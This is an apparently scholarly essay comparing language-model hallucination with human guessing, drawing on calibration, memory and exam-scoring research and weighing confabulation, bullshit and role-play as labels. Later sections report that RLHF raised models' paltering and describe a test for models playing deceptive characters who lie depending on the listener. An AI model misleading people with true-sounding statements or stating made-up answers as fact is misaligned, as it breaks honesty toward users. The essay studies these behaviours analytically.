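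At temperature 1, a language model draws each answer at random from its answer distribution. Nobody can read a person's distribution directly, so psychologists look for signs of it in repeated guesses. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) had people answer general-knowledge questions with a number and later guess again. The idea came from crowds. When many people guess the weight of an ox, their average has a much smaller error than a typical single guess, because some people guess too high and others too low. The experiment showed a similar benefit within one person, as Steegen and colleagues (2014) describe in a replication study, since the average of someone's two guesses tends to be closer to the truth than one guess alone.

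Averaging can help only if the two guesses go wrong in different ways. On average,

squared error of the average = (1 + ρ)/2 × squared error of one guess

where ρ is 1 if the second guess always repeats the first error and 0 if the errors have nothing to do with each other. A benefit from averaging means that ρ is below 1, so the second guess contains some error of its own. That is what we would expect if each guess were a fresh draw from a range of values the person finds plausible. It isn't proof, because someone could also remember a relevant fact between the two guesses.

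In many other tasks, people seem to decide on the basis of one or a few samples from their beliefs instead of using the whole distribution, as Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) discuss in *One and Done?* This looks wasteful. Suppose a walker is 75% confident that the path home is to the left, an example from *Guesswork* (2026), which develops a philosophical theory linking degrees of belief to guesses. If her confidence is well calibrated, she does best by always going left. Suppose that she instead follows whichever direction comes to mind, and that "left" comes to mind 75% of the time. She will then be right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. She could also let several directions come to mind and follow the majority:

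| How she chooses | Chance of taking the right path |
|---|---|
| tosses a coin | 50% |
| follows one sample | 62.5% |
| follows the majority of three samples | 67.2% |
| follows the majority of nine samples | 72.6% |
| always takes the likelier path | 75% |

One sample already gives her half of the possible improvement over a coin toss. Further samples take time and add less and less. Vul and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions about how long sampling takes, making many quick decisions, each based on very few samples, may be the best policy in the long run.

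This is the closest human parallel to the way DeepSeek-V3 produced its three birthdays, but sampling doesn't save a model time in the same way. A model computes the probability of every possible next token before it samples one, so taking the most likely token would take no longer. Sampling saves more time with whole answers, because finding the most likely one usually means generating many and grouping them by meaning. Repeated answers also measure spread more cleanly in models than in people, because people remember their first guess when they make the second, while a model in a new conversation has no record of it.

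People and models guess in much the same way by the spread criterion, and both also make errors that the criterion does not count as guesses. For example, many people confidently answer Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia, as Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) point out in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*.

### How exact should a guess be?

Someone who doesn't know an exact answer can give a vague one, which is more likely to be right but less informative. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, suggest that people trade accuracy against informativeness. They examined this in three studies in which participants ranked estimates of quantities by preference.

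According to *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021), people who guess aim for the best balance between accuracy and informativity, which is how specific an answer is. This trade-off explains why the most probable answer is often a poor guess. For example, "Some country will win the world cup", from *Guessing as compression*, is almost certain to be true but useless.

In a later summary, Dorst (2022) uses the example of guessing which of four law schools someone will attend. His figures imply probabilities of 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, and 32% for Stanford and NYU together. "Yale or Harvard" is a natural guess, while "Yale, Stanford or NYU" sounds odd, even though it is slightly more probable (70% against 68%). The second guess rules out only one school, while the first rules out two. On Dorst and Mandelkern's account, someone who cares most about being specific can say "Yale" and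 someone who cares most about being right can say "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" without either making a mistake.

A simple score of the kind they use makes the trade-off explicit:

score = p × J^r

Here p is the probability that the guess is true, r is the share of possible answers that it rules out, and J is a number, at least 1, that says how much the guesser values being specific. Suppose a man tries to remember the birthday of his colleague Maria. He is fairly sure it is in autumn (September to November) and has a vague memory of a party towards the end of September. With invented probabilities, his possible answers score as follows:

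| Guess | p | Score if J = 1 | Score if J = 10 | Score if J = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| some day of the year | 100% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1 |
| autumn | 90% | 0.90 | 5.1 | 161 |
| the last ten days of September | 35% | 0.35 | 3.3 | 290 |
| 30 September | 5% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 49 |

If he cares only about being right, he should give the empty answer, which rules out no dates. If J, the value he places on being informative, is moderate, he should say "autumn", and if it is high, "the last ten days of September". The exact date would come first only if J were at least about 10^34, because it rules out just nine more days than "the last ten days of September" and is a seventh as probable.

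Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, argues that Dorst and Mandelkern's formula breaks some plausible constraints on good guesses and offers another way to make the same trade-off. Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, also keep the trade-off but use simpler mathematics. None of them thinks a good guesser would always name the most likely single date, whatever its probability.

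People don't always choose the right level of detail, however. Early results in Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) suggested that they choose it strategically, but Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) later found an exception. In their account, people want an answer to be informative enough to be worth giving and likely enough to be correct. Someone who knows very little may have no answer that meets both standards. Participants in this position often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, even though they could be as vague as they liked. They could avoid the conflict by answering "don't know" when that option was available.

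People also give exact answers that they have little confidence in. For example, when researchers ask for a range that should almost certainly contain an unknown number, people nearly always make the range too narrow. The standard explanation is overconfidence, but Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that people treat the request as an invitation to guess, and that a range wide enough to be safe would be too uninformative. Yaniv and Foster (1997) likewise argue that researchers should judge such estimates partly by how useful they are to recipients.

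The prompt in the birthday test asked for a day and a month, so DeepSeek-V3's only acceptable responses were to give an exact date or decline. A benchmark that accepts one exact answer has a similar effect, since "in autumn" would be marked wrong. Some of the false precision in made-up answers may therefore come from the question, as it would for a person filling in a form.

Sampling tokens doesn't involve comparing "autumn" with "30 September". Training could still teach a model to give vaguer answers when its probability is spread over many answers, and a chatbot that did this reliably would be more like a good human guesser than one that samples an exact date.

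### Do people notice when they are guessing?

People sometimes feel that they know an answer they can't recall, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether this feeling is accurate. Participants tried to recall the answers to questions. When they failed, they judged whether they would recognize the answer if they saw it, and then took a multiple-choice test. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, people predicted fairly accurately which answers they would recognize.

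Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) found that the stronger people's feeling of knowing an answer was, the longer they searched their memory before giving up. This relationship was clear for questions they left unanswered, but it disappeared or even reversed for questions they had answered with a wrong guess.

People's feeling of knowing an answer seems to depend on how much comes to mind, whether or not it is right. Koriat (1995) sorted general-knowledge questions by how readily they prompted answers and how often those answers were correct. When the answers were usually correct, the feeling of knowing predicted whether people would recognize the right one. When the answers were usually wrong, the relationship was absent or negative. Koriat concludes that people have "no privileged access" to what is in their memory beyond what they can retrieve.

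Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers is similar, since it seems to have come from the familiarity of his name. In both cases, a cue that usually accompanies knowledge is present when the knowledge is missing, though the underlying processes may be quite different.

Koriat and Goldsmith measured the effect of misleading questions on 30 students at the University of Haifa. The test mixed 30 ordinary questions, 30 that tend to bring a wrong answer to mind, and 30 that rarely bring any answer to mind. Students had to answer every question and state their confidence.

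| | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 31% | 32% |
| Right answers | 28% | 12% |
| Gamma | 0.90 | 0.26 |

Gamma here is the correlation between confidence and being right. It is 1 if people are more confident in every right answer than in every wrong one, and 0 if there is no relationship. The students were no less confident on the misleading questions, although they were right less than half as often. By the awareness criterion, someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia isn't guessing, because she isn't aware of any doubt.

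If we leave out pairs of answers given equal confidence, the AUROC used for models equals (1 + gamma)/2, so a gamma of 0.90 becomes 0.95 and 0.26 becomes 0.63. On ordinary questions, the students' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than most signals taken from language models. On misleading questions, it did about as poorly as the methods that Cheang and colleagues tried on models' errors about familiar subjects. The comparison is rough because the questions differed and because the students had to write something even when nothing came to mind, and such answers are easy to recognize as wild guesses.

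#### Confidence on hard and easy questions

Confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones and still be too high or too low overall. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed research on this up to 1980. They found that weather forecasters, who usually have years of practice at stating probabilities, were quite well calibrated. People answering general-knowledge questions typically show the hard-easy effect, which means they are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

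A confidence that responds too weakly to difficulty is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose someone's confidence changes only half as much as her accuracy:

| Questions | Right | Confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard | 55% | 65% | 10 points too high |
| medium | 75% | 75% | none |
| easy | 95% | 85% | 10 points too low |

A person's confidence could vary too little between hard and easy questions simply because it is a noisy signal, so the hard-easy effect needn't involve vanity or wishful thinking. Language models could show the effect for the same reason.

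*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study of 11 models, none newer than 2025, found an average stated confidence of 88% when 79% of the answers were right. In one test, the researchers varied the difficulty but kept the kind of question the same. They told the models a person's sex and current minimum age, and asked them to guess the age at which that person would die and state how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years. The researchers calculated the real chance from US life tables. The models were overconfident for a margin of one year, stating 34.2% on average when the real chance was 9.6%, and underconfident for a margin of 20 years, stating 80.5% when the real chance was 92.0%.

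The averages conceal a large difference between kinds of model:

| | Average confidence | Average real chance | Hard-easy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.73 |

The coefficient measures how fast overconfidence rises as the best achievable score falls. A model that made the best guess every time and always stated the same confidence would have a coefficient of 1, and Claude Haiku 3 had 0.996. The reasoning models were much closer to 0, so most of the hard-easy effect in this test came from the chat models. The models may have been trained on the life tables, which could have helped them.

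Models also round their confidence as people do. The chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases and the reasoning models in 61.1%, but the underlying token probabilities are almost never multiples of 5%. The paper attributes this rounding to imitation of human text. If a model has learned how people usually state their confidence, then stating its own the same way is only weak evidence that it has a human-like sense of doubt.

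A model's stated confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), models first stated how confident they were that they could answer a question, then answered it in a separate step. This considerably reduced overconfidence on academic questions and made the models' confidence more sensitive to difficulty, as people's confidence is.

The 11-model study had no human participants of its own, and compared its results with older research on people. Trent Cash and colleagues ran people and chatbots on the same tasks in *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (2025). These included predicting the results of American football games and of the Academy Awards, and a picture-guessing game similar to Pictionary. An early poster by Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024) reports the football results. The figures below give the gap between confidence and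 accuracy in standard deviations, with a positive number for overconfidence:

| Predictor | Gap |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.06 |
| Bard, Google's chatbot at the time | 0.71 |
| People | −0.10 |

ChatGPT was well calibrated, Bard was overconfident (though the result was only marginally significant), and people were slightly underconfident. Neither people nor models were good at telling which of their predictions would come true, with gammas from 0.05 to 0.24 and no reliable difference between the two groups. Football results depend heavily on chance, so this part of the study is weak evidence about whether people or models notice gaps in their knowledge.

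People and language models differed most clearly when Cash and colleagues asked them how well they thought they had done. Both tended to be overconfident before answering, but only people appeared able to adjust their estimates afterwards, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. In Cash's example of the typical human pattern, someone expects to get 18 answers right, gets 15, and afterwards estimates about 16. Her estimate is still too high, but it is closer because she has learned from answering.

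A model that can't revise its estimate may still have information about whether each answer is right, as GPT-4 did when it rejected most of its own false explanations. The finding about revision therefore suggests that these chatbots failed to combine such information into a judgment of their overall performance. They are several generations old, so the difference from people may have narrowed.

Steyvers and Peters (2025) reviewed the wider evidence in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the review, *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, people and models asked to state their confidence as a percentage usually give higher percentages to right answers than to wrong ones, but both are overconfident. The summary adds that models may have more information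 about their uncertainty than they communicate. Researchers can check this by comparing a model's stated percentage with its token probabilities. They have no such second measure for people and must rely mainly on what people say and do.

Practice can improve calibration in both people and models. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people to judge probabilities. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training. The improvement from training carried over modestly to several related tasks but not at all to two others. Models trained with Damani and colleagues' reward for honest confidence also improved much more on the kind of question used in training than on other datasets, so transfer was limited in both cases.

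People can therefore fail the awareness criterion too, especially when a wrong answer comes easily to mind. But they ordinarily notice when they are guessing, and this doubt strongly influences whether they answer.

### Do people weigh the cost of an error?

Koriat and Goldsmith describe how doubt could influence the decision to answer. A person retrieves the best candidate answer she can find and estimates the probability that it is right, written Pa. She also sets a minimum probability, Prc, which depends on what she would gain from a right answer and lose from a wrong one. Then she follows a simple rule:

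answer if Pa ≥ Prc, and otherwise abstain

The minimum plays the same role as the correctness threshold in the scoring rules for language models. The rule can fail if her estimates don't separate right answers from wrong ones, if she ignores her estimates when she decides whether to answer, or if she sets the minimum at the wrong level. If she had no idea which of her answers were right, withholding some would leave her with fewer right answers and no better accuracy among those she gave.

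To test the model, the researchers gave 71 students the same 60 general-knowledge questions twice. One group wrote their own answers, and the other chose from five options. The first time, everyone had to answer every question and state their confidence. The second time, they could leave questions blank. A right answer earned one Israeli shekel, and an error cost some students one shekel and others ten.

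| | Had to answer | Error costs 1 | Error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers right, written | 47% | 76% | 88% |
| Share of answers right, multiple choice | 64% | 84% | 91% |
| Questions answered, both formats | 60 | 31 | 27 |
| Minimum confidence, estimated from behaviour | | 61% | 84% |
| Minimum that maximizes expected winnings | | 50% | 91% |

The students followed the rule closely. A single minimum confidence for each student accounted for 92% of their decisions to answer or abstain. Their confidence averaged 89% for the answers they later submitted and 29% for those they withheld. Students who faced a larger penalty for errors also had a higher minimum, though the difference was smaller than it should have been. The researchers assigned the two penalties at random, so the difference comes from the penalty and not from the groups' existing habits.

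When Wang and colleagues announced large penalties, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence had little effect on whether it answered. The students did act on their confidence, and if anything they trusted it too much. Among students who wrote their own answers, confidence had a gamma of 0.97 with submitting an answer but 0.87 with being right. On misleading questions, they kept relying on their confidence even though it barely predicted whether they were right.

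The human results also suggest caution about some tests of models. When the penalty increased tenfold, the students answered only four fewer questions out of 60. Many of their confidence ratings were close to 0% or 100%, and changing the threshold doesn't affect answers at those extremes. A model whose abstention rate changes only slightly may therefore be behaving sensibly, unless other evidence shows that its confidence in many answers fell between the two thresholds.

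People can also lose by answering too many questions. When a wrong answer loses ten times what a right one earns, answering pays on average only if more than 91% of the submitted answers are right. The students who wrote their own answers reached 88%. Going by the averages, each had about 23 right answers and three wrong ones, for a loss of roughly seven shekels. The four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment also scored below zero, at a penalty of nine. The students had less reason to hold back, because the researchers had promised that nobody would have to pay any losses. In an earlier experiment by Koriat and Goldsmith, a single error cost participants everything they had won, and a quarter of them submitted no wrong answers.

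### Should exams penalize guessing?

Kalai and colleagues borrowed their exam analogy from a setting where researchers have argued about penalties for decades. Many multiple-choice exams have used formula scoring, which takes off enough for each wrong answer to cancel the benefit of picking at random. With five options, the usual penalty is a quarter of a point. A random pick then earns

1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0

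on average. If a student can rule out even one option, a random pick from the other four earns 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/4), or about 0.06 points. So a student who wants the highest expected score never loses by answering, and usually gains.

Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) point out in *To Guess or Not to Guess* that exams that penalize wrong answers usually come with instructions that discourage guessing. Students who follow those instructions give up points that bolder students collect. They think it is very hard to write adequate instructions for students who misjudge their own uncertainty or care about something other than their expected score. They conclude that examiners should count right answers and impose no penalty for wrong ones.

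That is nearly the opposite of what Kalai and colleagues recommend for language models, although both arguments start from the same arithmetic. An examiner wants to compare students' knowledge, and if everyone answers every question, nobody gains an advantage by being bold. A student's wrong answer also does no harm outside the exam, whereas a chatbot's may mislead someone who relies on it, so a benchmark should partly measure whether the model abstains at the right time. The penalty in formula scoring is also smaller. With five options, answering raises the expected score once confidence exceeds only 20%, while a penalty of nine points raises that threshold to 90%.

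Research on exams also shows that people don't respond to penalties by calculation alone. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* describes three experiments in which participants imagined taking a test and said how certain they would need to be before answering a question. The experiments concerned framing, meaning whether a rule presents the same consequences as gains or as losses. Prospect theory holds that people generally react more strongly to a loss than to an equal gain, so a student might answer a question when the rule is described one way and skip it when the same rule is described the other way.

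Such a student would partly fail the stakes criterion, since the real penalty for an error is the same under both descriptions. Language models can depend on wording much more crudely. Moon trained a model to be cautious, and his request for a short reply undid that caution. The request had nothing to do with gains or losses, while a change of framing at least describes them differently.

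## Do confabulation, bullshit or role-play describe it better?

Calling DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays "guesses" suggests that the model had some doubt about them, or at least could have. The rival descriptions don't suggest this, since patients who confabulate feel sure of what they say, bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true, and actors needn't believe their lines.

### False memories without doubt

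Confabulation is a symptom of some brain injuries and diseases. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* defines it as the production of false memories without an intention to deceive. Patients feel strongly that these memories are right, resist correction and may act on them. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* gives the nickname "honest lying" and reports that some patients have set off by train for a job they held when they were young.

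If hallucinations are like confabulation, a model should process a made-up answer much as it processes a fact it has learned. Cheang and colleagues found that errors about familiar subjects were hard to tell from recalled facts, so those errors come close to confabulation. Errors about unfamiliar people were easier to detect and fit the description less well.

In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) give three reasons for preferring "confabulation" to "hallucination". First, it doesn't imply that a model has sensory experiences. Second, it is more considerate of people with mental illness and doesn't suggest malice. Third, it needn't imply a disorder, because healthy people also confabulate a little when they reconstruct everyday memories.

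The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater object in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that the word "confabulation" makes false answers sound exceptional, as if a model remembered its true answers and made up only the false ones. They point out that a model produces both by predicting the next token. This is correct but proves less than it seems to, because next-token prediction can rely on a stored fact in one case and on a general pattern in another.

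A more serious problem for the comparison is that researchers dispute whether confabulating patients fill gaps in memory. People who apply the term to language models usually assume that they do. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* argues that the evidence has refuted this assumption. When researchers ask confabulating patients "What did you do on March 13, 1985?", the patients typically say that they don't know, as healthy people do. Kalai's birthday is a similar question for nearly everyone, and DeepSeek-V3 gave three dates. In this respect, the model behaved more like a student in an exam than a typical confabulating patient.

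*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes one exception, a patient with this memory disorder who confabulated unusually often on "don't know" questions about events in his own life. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* suggests that a wish to fill gaps explains some of the false statements patients make in conversation, but not the confabulations they act on.

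Another theory, described in *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia*, is that many confabulations are true memories that patients place at the wrong time, which would explain why some patients leave for a job they used to have. Yet another is that patients confabulate because they don't properly check whether what comes to mind is right.

#### Does a model monitor its memory?

If confabulation is a failure of monitoring, the comparison with language models holds only if they have monitoring that can fail. The argument that they have none starts from the fact that the generation procedure keeps no record of how probable each token was. Hicks and colleagues go further and deny that models remember at all.

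On the other hand, the "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to do part of what a monitor does, but they respond to the name in the question. A person asked for a paper by Karpathy might think of a title and then realize that someone else wrote it. The experiments didn't show that Claude, when asked the same question, checked the title it gave. So the best-supported version of the confabulation view is the fairly narrow claim that a model has a rough check on whether it knows a subject, that the check sometimes passes a question it should have stopped, and that nothing later catches the mistake.

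Machine-learning researchers also use "confabulation" in ways that conflict with the clinical sense, which depends on the patient's conviction. Farquhar and colleagues reserve it for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. DeepSeek-V3's three dates fit that definition without showing anything like conviction. A model that gave the same false birthday a hundred times would resemble the convinced patient, but its error would fall outside the definition. Sui and colleagues mention another use, for cases in which a model's answer disagrees with what a probe finds inside it. That is nearly the reverse of honest lying, because the patient's false statement is supposed to agree with everything the patient is aware of.

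#### Made-up answers as stories

Sui and colleagues define confabulation in yet another way, as an impulse to turn the available information into a consistent story, even if that means inventing details. They argue that this impulse has value because people use stories to make sense of things and to communicate. They also argue that developers who tried to remove every confabulation might damage a model's ability to write coherently.

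To test the link with storytelling, they trained a classifier to recognize stories posted on the website Reddit. They then took the probability it gave to "story" as a measure of how story-like a reply was, and applied it to three sets of dialogues:

| Dataset | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Average score, hallucinated | Average score, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | people | 0.620 | 0.518 |
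| BEGIN | people and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The hallucinated replies scored higher in all three datasets. But people wrote the hallucinated replies that produced the large difference in FaithDial, so it can't show how language models behave. In HaluEval, the only dataset whose hallucinations all come from a chatbot, the difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with about half in the other two. More story-like replies also tended to be more coherent, but the relationship was very weak, with a pseudo-R² (roughly, the share of the variation that a statistical model accounts for) of 0.004. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people benefit from such replies.

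A wish to tell a story might help to explain an invented biography. It has little to offer on "15-06", which contains no story.

### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made "bullshit" a technical term in a 1986 essay. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, as *The Polite Liar* (2025) explains, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care how things really are. A student who talks fluently about a book she hasn't read is bullshitting in this sense. Some of what she says may be true, but she would have said it even if it were false. Frankfurt adds that a bullshitter always tries to deceive people about what he is up to, even if he doesn't try to deceive them about the facts (quoted in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a Language Log post about Hicks and colleagues' article).

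Hicks, Humphries and Slater call any utterance bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and soft bullshit if not.

They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, which is to produce text that looks human. Either way, it is indifferent to truth. They admit that a rock doesn't intend to convey truths either, but reply that a rock doesn't produce text that looks like a series of claims. They are less sure that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. If we can treat its function of imitating a person as an intention, then it intends to pass for a speaker with beliefs and aims, and that would mislead people about its agenda.

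On this view, a correct birthday is as much bullshit as a wrong one, because the charge concerns how the model produces its answers.

#### Knowing the truth and caring about it

The internal signals of error that researchers have found don't refute the bullshit view, because a speaker can have information about the truth without caring about it. A salesman may know a car's mileage exactly and still say whatever sells it. A probe that detects wrong answers shows at most that the model is more like this salesman than like a student who hasn't read the book he is discussing.

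Evidence that a model uses the information is more important. If a model were wholly indifferent to truth, asking it to answer less often should remove right and wrong answers at similar rates. When Kalai and colleagues stated a penalty for errors, Grok 4 appears to have dropped many more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport, although "tennis" would have sounded convincing.

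Other results fit the bullshit view better. The model that Damani and colleagues rewarded only for right answers had useful information about its errors, but its stated confidence was unrelated to them. Indifference to truth seems to come in degrees and depend on training, which is hard to reconcile with an argument that derives it from the basic design of every language model.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats bullshit as a matter of degree and proposes a "Bullshit Index" to measure a model's indifference to truth. It reports that indifference increased with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its replies. The clearest increase was in paltering, or misleading people with true statements. Paltering is a good example of bullshit, but it isn't hallucination, so a model that scores high on such an index doesn't necessarily hallucinate more.

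*The Polite Liar* locates indifference to truth in the training reward. On its account, a system bullshits if it is rewarded for sounding convincing, whether or not it is accurate. No one has to intend this, and the paper calls it "bullshit without bullshitter". Training on human approval can fit this description, since a person who rates a reply may not know whether a date in it is right. A reward for correct answers doesn't fit, because it depends on the truth. But that reward treats a false answer the same as "I don't know", so a model trained on it can gain by answering and loses nothing if it is wrong, which is closer to guessing than to bullshit.

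#### Judging the answer instead of the model

Jeremy Wyatt, a philosopher, reviews the debate in a talk, *Output first*. Wyatt reports three objections that Gunkel and Coghlan made to Hicks and colleagues in 2025:

- Developers train some models to be correct, and these appear to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading.
- A human bullshitter could care about the truth but doesn't, while it is highly contentious whether a language model could care at all.
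- If everything a model writes is bullshit, the word can't separate an invented list of articles from a useful review of a draft.

Gunkel and Coghlan would therefore judge the output without considering the model's attitude. Wyatt builds on this with an idea from Florian Cova, who describes bullshit as something that seems valuable until one looks closely. Wyatt's example is a tourist in Nice who orders the "Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and gets sardines in oil. Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. He says that something is bullshitting when it carries out a process that produces bullshit more often than not.

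By this definition, "15-06" is bullshit to someone who wants to know Kalai's birthday. A correct date picked by luck would not be bullshit, but the model would still have been bullshitting, because picking dates at random nearly always fails. If we loosely treat answering SimpleQA questions as a single process, o4-mini was bullshitting, because it got most of them wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro was not.

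This version avoids the dispute about whether models can care, but the label doesn't show whether the model was in doubt. A myth that a model firmly learned from its training text fails to further the inquiry just as a random date does, so both count as bullshit.

### Telling made-up answers from sincere mistakes

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a dialogue agent as a language model that continues a kind of script. The script opens with text from the developer that introduces a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model writes what that character would plausibly say next. People can then talk about the character's beliefs and aims without claiming that the model has any.

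The model doesn't settle on one character in advance, though. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to the game of 20 questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it through yes-or-no questions. A person picks an object at the start. A model need not pick anything and only has to give answers that are consistent with the earlier ones. If the other player gives up and asks for the object, the model names one that fits, and if the player regenerates that reply, it may name a different one that fits equally well. In the same way, there need be no date that DeepSeek-V3 "had in mind" before it wrote "15-06". (A model that reasons in writing could note down an object first, as Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge.)

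They then separate three ways of saying something false, and suggest how to recognize each from a model's behaviour:

1. A model that makes things up gives answers with very different meanings when someone regenerates its reply many times.
2. A model that makes an error "in good faith" gives nearly the same answer each time, because it plays an honest character and has learned something false. For example, a model whose training ended before the 2022 football World Cup will keep saying that France are the champions.
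3. A model that plays a deceptive character may also repeat itself, but its answers change with the listener. A dishonest car dealer lies about the age of a car to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age.

The World Cup answer happens to be a good match for the theory that confabulations are true memories displaced in time.

A researcher could apply the test to a fabricated birthday for Kalai by regenerating the reply, say, 50 times at temperature 1. Dozens of different dates would mean the model was making them up. If nearly all the replies gave 15 June, the researcher would ask again in new conversations, once as a stranger and once as someone claiming to be Kalai's sister. A model with a false date in its weights should give 15 June both times, whereas a model playing a liar should avoid lying to the sister, who would know the real date.

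The first step is the same as the spread criterion, so the same dates count as made up whether the answers are described as role-play or guesses. The later steps are less reliable. In Simhi and colleagues' experiments, models gave firm wrong answers when a child asked for help with a school project, but answered the same questions correctly without that text. By this test, a firm answer that changes with the listener looks like deception, even though the child had no special knowledge or ignorance that a liar could exploit. To show deception, the answers would have to change according to what each listener could check.

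Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models and say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects their account. If post-training has concentrated a model's probability on one invented date, the model will look as if it has made an honest mistake.

The best objection to the role-play view is that it fits almost any answer. If the model states the birthday, it is playing a knowledgeable assistant, and if it admits ignorance, it is playing an honest one. The view makes a prediction only if someone specifies beforehand which character the model is playing. Some evidence does favour it, since Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default when it plays the assistant, as it would if caution were part of the role. But it answers when a name is familiar from training, and the role doesn't explain why Michael Jordan is familiar and Michael Batkin is not.

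### Does a guess need a guesser?

Shanahan and colleagues think it makes little sense to say that a dialogue agent literally has beliefs or intentions. They therefore hold that it can't literally make an honest mistake or tell a lie, though the characters it plays can. In their view, the agent itself can still make things up. Whether it can also guess depends on whether a guess requires a belief.

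There are good reasons to think that one of these terms describes a hallucinated answer better than "guess" does. *Guesswork* (2026) derives guesses from degrees of belief, and on Koriat and Goldsmith's account a person judges how likely an answer is before deciding to give it. Having a probability for each output isn't enough to make one of them a guess. A lottery machine gives every ball an equal chance, but nobody would say it had guessed a birthday by dropping number 15. Guessing may also require a speech act that chatbots can't perform. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) links the charge of bullshit to the view that chatbots can't make genuine assertions, and someone who accepts that view could say, for similar reasons, that they can't make genuine guesses.

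The alternative is a functional sense, in which a system guesses if its states play the roles that doubt and the wish to answer play in a person. Hicks and colleagues appeal to a version of this idea, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means describing a system as if it had beliefs and desires because this helps to predict what it will do. *Machine Bullshit* also treats AI systems as agents. Wyatt is more cautious and defines his terms so that they require no awareness or concern, but he allows that it may eventually be right to describe more advanced models in human terms.

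A functionalist can reply that the lottery machine would have dropped the same ball whatever anyone had asked, while a model's probabilities depend on the question and on what the model has learned. A model asked for Giovanni Bianchi's native language should favour Italian, and responding to evidence in this way is one of the functions of a belief.

One advantage of the functional sense is that it can turn out to be wrong about a particular model. Dennett's method assumes that the system is roughly rational. Moon's trained model lost its caution when merely asked for a short reply, so describing it as weighing risks would have led to a bad prediction. Grok 4's behaviour under stated penalties fits that description better, though the model still answered too often.

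A functional sense of belief is therefore enough to predict when a model will answer. Whether the model literally believes anything matters more when people want to blame it for an answer. We can criticize a student for bluffing because she knew she was unsure and hid it. The functional evidence doesn't settle whether a model can deserve the same criticism.

### Could the model have held the answer back?

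Each word also suggests what went wrong, and so what might help:

| Description | What a user may expect | Could the model have withheld the error? | What a developer may try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | doubts that the model could express if asked | yes, if it can use its doubt | rewarding abstention |
| Confabulation | sincere answers with no sign of doubt | no, unless something checks its answers | adding a check |
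| Bullshit | convincing answers, true or not | perhaps, but it had no reason to | making rewards depend on truth |
| Role-play | whatever suits the character | yes, if the character would | changing the character |

Cheang and colleagues tried to teach Llama 3 8B to decline to answer, and their results give some idea of where "guess" and "confabulation" each apply. The training worked much better on errors about subjects the model had weak associations with than on errors that came from strong associations. A developer who thought every error was a guess would expect too much from such training, and one who thought every error was a confabulation might not try it.

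Calling everything a chatbot writes "bullshit", in Hicks and colleagues' sense, gives users a reason to be wary of all of it. This protects them from invented references but doesn't help them decide what to check first. Answers that change when a user repeats the question deserve the most suspicion, but a user who believes all answers are equally empty has no reason to repeat the question.

A single sentence in the prompt may be enough to change the character. When Moon told small models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained far more often, even with no stated threshold. We would expect this if the prompt had made abstaining a normal reply for the character they were playing. But such a character may also abstain on facts the model has learned, so a developer would still have to check which answers had disappeared.
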